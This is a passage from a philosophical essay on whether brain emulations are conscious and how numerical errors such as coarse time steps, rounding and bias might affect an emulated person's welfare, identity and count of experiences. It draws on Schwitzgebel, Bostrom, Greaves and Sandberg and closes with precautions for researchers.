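Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline Consciousness*, argues that there are four options for any such range of systems: none of them is conscious, all of them are, there is a sharp boundary, or consciousness is vague and has indeterminate cases. The first two are hard to believe here. A sharp boundary would mean, for example, that an emulation with a step of 3.41 milliseconds had experiences and one with a step of 3.42 milliseconds had none. Schwitzgebel defends the fourth option. In a borderline case, it is neither true nor false that there is something it is like to be the system. Being a borderline case is different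 from feeling groggy, since a groggy person definitely has experiences.

Many people find borderline cases of consciousness impossible to imagine. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the philosopher Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* compares consciousness to a light that is either on or off, since even a dim light is definitely on. But the review also notes that consciousness would have to allow borderline cases if it is a physical property of the usual complicated kind.

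Schwitzgebel's blog post *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* describes what an in-between case might look like. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. This usually happens in a sudden burst of activity called ignition. An artificial system could make information available to only some of these processes, or ignite only partially. A slightly too long time step might cause this in an emulation by delaying some signals until others had faded.

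The network's activity might also change abruptly as the time step grows. If it stayed stable up to a step of 3.1 milliseconds and fell into seizure-like synchrony at 3.2, consciousness could stop there even if no law of nature set a threshold for step size. A sharp boundary would be surprising only where the activity changed smoothly.

### Bostrom's fractions of an experience

In the cases so far, a fading experience would also change in character. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) suggests that the character could stay exactly the same while the amount of experience shrank. Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and asks what happens if its parts work only some of the time.

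An AND gate, a basic part of a computer, outputs a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Imagine a computer built from gates that follow this rule 99% of the time. It would usually go wrong, but on a very lucky run every gate would give the right output, and the computer would go through the same states as a reliable one. Now imagine a series of lucky runs on less and less reliable computers, ending with one whose gates give outputs that have nothing to do with their inputs. The reliable computer at the start runs the program, but the last one doesn't run any program and only goes through the same states by accident.

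For computers of intermediate reliability, Bostrom rules out some parts of the experience disappearing before others, because every gate is equally unreliable. He also finds it implausible that the whole experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as reliability drops, so a computer might produce 0.85 of a mind. On this view, if a pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3, it would feel the same to the subject, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

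This matters for another of Chalmers's arguments for conscious computers. He imagines surgeons replacing the neurons of a man called Joe, one at a time, with chips that behave exactly as the neurons did. If silicon couldn't support experience, Joe's bright reds might fade to a dull pink while he went on insisting that they were bright. Chalmers thinks a rational, attentive person wouldn't be so wrong about his own experience, and concludes that Joe's experience wouldn't fade. Bostrom replies that the quantity of Joe's experience might fall while its quality stayed the same, so Joe would have nothing to notice.

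Bostrom answers the objection that an experience either happens or doesn't by pointing out that it already makes sense to ask whether an experience exists in one copy or two, so the question isn't simply yes or no. Someone might also say that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer runs the program, as Schwitzgebel would say of a borderline case. Bostrom says that fractions could then make our vague concept of a mind more precise.

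Another problem is that the human brain's own parts are unreliable. At most synapses, about half of spikes release no transmitter. If unreliability reduced the quantity of experience, people would have much less of it than they could. The natural reply is that the brain's program is a rule about probabilities, which the brain follows perfectly well. But an emulation with good pseudorandom noise follows the same rule, so its simulated failures wouldn't reduce its experience either.

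Bostrom's fractions also don't apply to long time steps or rounding. A computer that uses a coarse step reliably runs a slightly different program, which might produce a different experience or none, but not 85% of the original one. The fractions would apply to hardware faults, but they would hardly matter at the scale of a brain. Updating 86 billion neurons 10,000 times a second takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ updates a second. An error rate of one in a billion would cause nearly a million faults a second, making a flawless run practically impossible. To have a fair chance of one flawless second, the computer would need an error rate of about one in 10¹⁵, and at that reliability the fraction would be almost exactly 1.

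Even so, less consciousness might mean less moral weight. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats as an open question whether two equally intense pains could differ in how conscious they are, and therefore in how bad they are.

### Every later experience is different

Even if an emulation stays fully conscious, its arithmetic will affect which experiences it has. In a chaotic network, switching from single to double precision would, within a second or so, change which neurons fire, and then what the person thinks, says and does. Over several years in a virtual world, one setting might lead to a happy marriage and the other to a lonely old age. Whoever chose the setting would have caused this outcome but could not have foreseen it.

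The philosopher James Lenman discussed a similar problem about ordinary actions in 2000, arguing that we have almost no idea whether our actions do more good than harm overall. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) explain, many actions affect which people will exist, and those people's actions have further effects that nobody can trace. The consequences we can foresee are only a tiny part of the total.

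Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which affects who meets whom and which children they conceive, and everything those children do is then partly a result of the help. Greaves rejects the ideas that such effects fade over time and that the good and bad ones actually cancel out. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to be good or bad, the size of their total typically grows in proportion to √n, so the total will probably be far from zero.

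The unforeseeable effects do cancel in expectation. Helping the old lady could just as plausibly prevent a dictator in the next century as lead to one, so we can decide whether to help her based on the foreseeable effects.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle can assign conflicting probabilities to the same possibility. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, we might give "red" a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or a much lower one, because there are many colours. Greaves accepts that the principle fails in general, but argues that it is clearly right in some cases, such as when each story has an exact counterpart.

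The last digit of a simulated voltage seems to be a case of this kind. Nobody has any reason to think that rounding one neuron's voltage up by a ten-millionth of a millivolt would lead to a happier life than rounding it down. So the experimenter has no reason to prefer either, although the choice will make the person's life go better or worse. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between easy and hard cases fails, which would make unforeseeable consequences a bigger problem than she thinks. But even a critic would struggle to find a more symmetrical choice than whether to round up or down.

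### A million simulated days

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that a laboratory simulates a million separate days in the life of an emulated person, and that we can score each day's welfare on a scale where 0 is neutral. With perfect arithmetic, the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 7. We then compare three kinds of imperfect arithmetic:

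| Arithmetic | Effect on each day | Change in total welfare | Days below neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | None | About 2,100 |
| Reshuffling errors | Replaces the day with another typical one | Typically 8,000 points, up or down | About 2,100 |
| Constant shift | The same, and lowers the score by 0.1 | About −100,000 points | About 2,200 |
| Extra spread | Standard deviation rises to 10, mean unchanged | Typically 10,000 points, up or down | About 23,000 |

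Reshuffling changes a typical day's score by several points, far more than the constant shift of 0.1. But the changes go in both directions and mostly cancel, averaging less than a hundredth of a point per day over a million days. The constant shift is too small for anyone to notice in a single day, yet it lowers total welfare by more than ten times as much as reshuffling changes it. Reshuffling is like scatter in a neuron's firing rate, and the constant shift is like bias.

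The last row shows that unbiased errors can still do harm. If the arithmetic made the emulation's moods more extreme in both directions, the average day would be as good as before, but more than ten times as many days would be worse than neutral. Anyone who thinks that preventing misery matters more than adding happiness should object to this. Ordinary rounding in a chaotic network is probably like the second row, where the emulation follows a different path within the same range and bad days don't become more common.

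*Clues for Consequentialists*, a critique of Lenman, makes a related point about bias. It argues on statistical grounds that we can know certain patterns of action tend to turn out better, even though we can't predict the distant effects of a single act. Applying a numerical method is such a pattern, because the program does it trillions of times a second for as long as the emulation runs.

### Errors that are not symmetrical

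If artificial synchrony from a coarse time grid occasionally caused an emulation to have a seizure, there would be no reason to expect other errors to produce an equally intense good state just as often. The harm would add up, so one seizure in every thousand simulated days would mean a thousand seizures in a million days.

If numerical errors caused seizure-like activity in a simulated brain, the harm would depend on how far the activity spread. People usually lose consciousness in a generalised seizure, so a large one might involve no suffering until it ended, though people often wake confused and in pain. A seizure confined to one part of the brain can leave the person aware, and some people with temporal-lobe epilepsy feel sudden, intense fear. A small amount of artificial synchrony might therefore be worse for the subject than a lot of it. A modeller who treats seizure-like activity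 as proof that the simulation isn't conscious could miss this suffering.

For other biases, it is hard even to know which direction is worse. Suppose a coarse time step makes every neuron fire 3% too often. This might strengthen pain and anxiety, but it might also make the person more alert and interested. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for situations like this, where there are reasons to expect systematic effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Her own example is how saving children from malaria affects population size.

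The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the reasons on each side differ in kind. But unlike someone giving to charity, the modeller can remove the cause of the problem by using a shorter time step or a better numerical method, and then nobody needs to know whether a 3% excess of spikes feels good or bad.

### Is it still the same person?

Errors could also affect who the emulated person is. Shores discusses the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that a person is a pattern of processes and survives wherever that pattern continues, whatever the material.

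Shores worries that noise would turn the copy into somebody else, but the original would drift just as much because of its own noise.

This reply shows that an emulation can drift apart from the original without being disqualified, but not that it is the original person. If the original is still alive, there are two people with the same past, and one person can't be identical to two. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in such cases isn't identity but that someone in the future has the right connections to the person's memories, intentions and character. On his view, rounding that changes what an emulation thinks about on a particular day doesn't threaten what matters, but an error that damages memories or alters character does.

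An error in learning could do that. If a coarse time step strengthened synapses that the brain would have weakened, the emulation might become more fearful or impulsive than the original would have. Its makers could test for this by running several emulations from the same starting state, some with coarse arithmetic and some with fine, each with a different random seed. Differences within each group would show how much one person can vary by chance. If the two groups differed by more than that, the arithmetic would be changing who these people became.

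A change of identity wouldn't necessarily harm the emulation, who might be happy as a different person. But it would matter a great deal to someone who had agreed to a brain-destroying scan because they expected to survive as the emulation.

### One mind or two?

An emulation that draws its noise from a seed raises the further problem of how to count experiences, because its makers can repeat it exactly or run two copies in lockstep on separate computers. Bostrom calls the view that two identical runs produce two experiences Duplication, and the view that they produce only one Unification.

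He argues for Duplication mainly from the consequences of denying it. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case chance has probably produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any additional pain. Observations would also stop being evidence. Scientists believe the universe's background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin because most measurements show that. But under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once in an infinite universe, including the rare mistaken reading of 3.1.

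In a 2008 online discussion, a participant signing as Bruno called the ethical part of this argument wishful thinking. That seems fair, since a view can have terrible consequences and still be true. Bostrom also has an argument that doesn't depend on ethics. Under Unification, whether someone's brain produces an experience tonight could depend on what happened in a distant galaxy millions of years ago, with no physical connection between the two. This makes Duplication the better working assumption.

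Bostrom also asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines dividing each copper wire in a computer lengthwise into two halves. Drawing an imaginary line along the wires changes nothing, but inserting insulation along that line does, because current can no longer bypass a fault in one half by flowing through the other. Moving the halves apart after that makes no further difference. The number of minds depends on whether the halves could act independently, even if they never do.

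Guarding against numerical errors could add suffering. Engineers often catch hardware faults by doing a calculation twice and comparing the results. On Bostrom's account, if two computers each simulate the same painful day and compare their results in the evening, there are two minds and twice as much pain. If two circuits instead merge their results after every elementary operation, there is only one mind on his account, because no independent stretch of calculation is long enough to support an experience.

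Two copies that use different arithmetic, such as single and double precision, might have indistinguishable experiences for a fraction of a second, but after that even a supporter of Unification would count two people. Copies that regularly exchange and merge their states would be harder to count. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes an imaginary mind spread across many bodies that is neither definitely one subject nor definitely several, and suggests that some actual minds might be like this too.

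### Caution when nobody knows

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, Sandberg thinks we should assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, pinching a simulated rat's tail would be wrong if pinching a real rat's tail would be.

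The principle allows for evidence to the contrary. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg says that if an emulation's electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's, that would suggest the simulation isn't close at all. He says something like an epileptic seizure might also suggest that there was no consciousness, but is closer to being worrisome.

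Numerical errors make this exception harder to apply. Suppose a researcher runs a rat emulation with a coarse time step, sees abnormal activity and concludes that the rules of animal research don't apply. If the activity had been normal, the researcher would have had to protect the virtual rat, so the researcher would have avoided that duty through careless arithmetic. The abnormal activity might also come from a rat that is conscious and unwell. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's similar worry that the first conscious machines would have many deficits and suffer from them.

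In the blog post *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, Sandberg argues that, as a general rule, careful design should plan for the most awkward possibility rather than the most reassuring one. Which possibility is most awkward depends on the decision. A researcher planning a painful experiment should plan for the possibility that a crude emulation can suffer. A dying patient considering a destructive scan should plan for the possibility that an emulation experiences nothing, or that a small bias will slowly change its character. The same evidence about time steps could therefore justify both protecting an emulation and advising the patient against becoming one.

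Caution has a downside, because virtual animals could replace living ones in many experiments. If strict rules made emulation too expensive, researchers would go on using real rats, whose capacity for pain is in much less doubt. Sandberg doesn't want to end emulation research, and suggests virtual painkillers that leave out the signals corresponding to pain, which could work better than any real drug. But leaving out these signals changes the model, so the method would be useless in a study of pain and might hide numerical faults in the silenced circuits.

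### What an experimenter would owe the subject

The obvious check for bias is a convergence test, in which a modeller repeats a run with shorter time steps and more digits. But each repeat on a whole emulated brain may create another conscious subject, so a cautious experimenter would start with single cells and small patches of tissue, which few people think could be conscious.

Small-scale tests are also much more sensitive. Detecting the constant shift of 0.1 in the invented example by comparing welfare scores would take about 90,000 pairs of simulated days. Suppose the same arithmetic raises firing rates by 0.5%. A million cells firing five times a second produce 50 million spikes in ten simulated seconds. If the cells fired independently and at random, chance would change that total by only about 0.014%, so the bias would be obvious. Real neurons are not independent, so the test would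 need longer runs, but far less than thousands of days.

Some further precautions follow from the arguments above:

- Test excitatory and inhibitory cells separately, and include the circuits for pain, fear and sleep, since a bias there could harm the subject while barely changing the brain's average activity.
- Measure synchrony throughout the run, and stop automatically if it rises too far. Going back to an earlier saved state would spare the subject the memory of a seizure, but wouldn't undo what they had already felt.
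- Save enough measurements that nobody needs to repeat a painful run to analyse it. Under Duplication, replaying it with the same seed would create the same pain again.
- Ask the subject, if it is a person who can answer, and let them stop the run. They might notice sudden changes but not a slow drift in mood, since they would have nothing to compare it with.

Halving the time step nearly doubles the computation, so an experimenter with a fixed budget may have to choose between accuracy and the number or length of the runs. Fewer, more accurate runs are usually better for the subject, because a bias repeats in every run. Once rounding errors are unbiased and well below the noise, extra digits help little, because they only change which typical life the subject has.

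*Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a matter of designing good institutions than of individual ethics. That seems right for numerical checks, because a researcher with a deadline has reasons to accept a coarse time step and the emulated mind may be unable to complain. A funder or ethics committee could require the results of convergence tests before approving a run, as committees already require evidence about drug doses.

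The general guidance on conscious AI is recent and contains little about numerical details. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) advises organisations to develop conscious systems only if this would help people understand AI consciousness and prevent suffering, and if they have effective ways to limit the risk of suffering. It also recommends working in phases, with strict safety procedures and expert advice. These principles would cover an emulation, but they set no standard for time steps, precision or noise. Emulation researchers haven't agreed on one either, so for now a committee would have to rely on the modeller's own tests.
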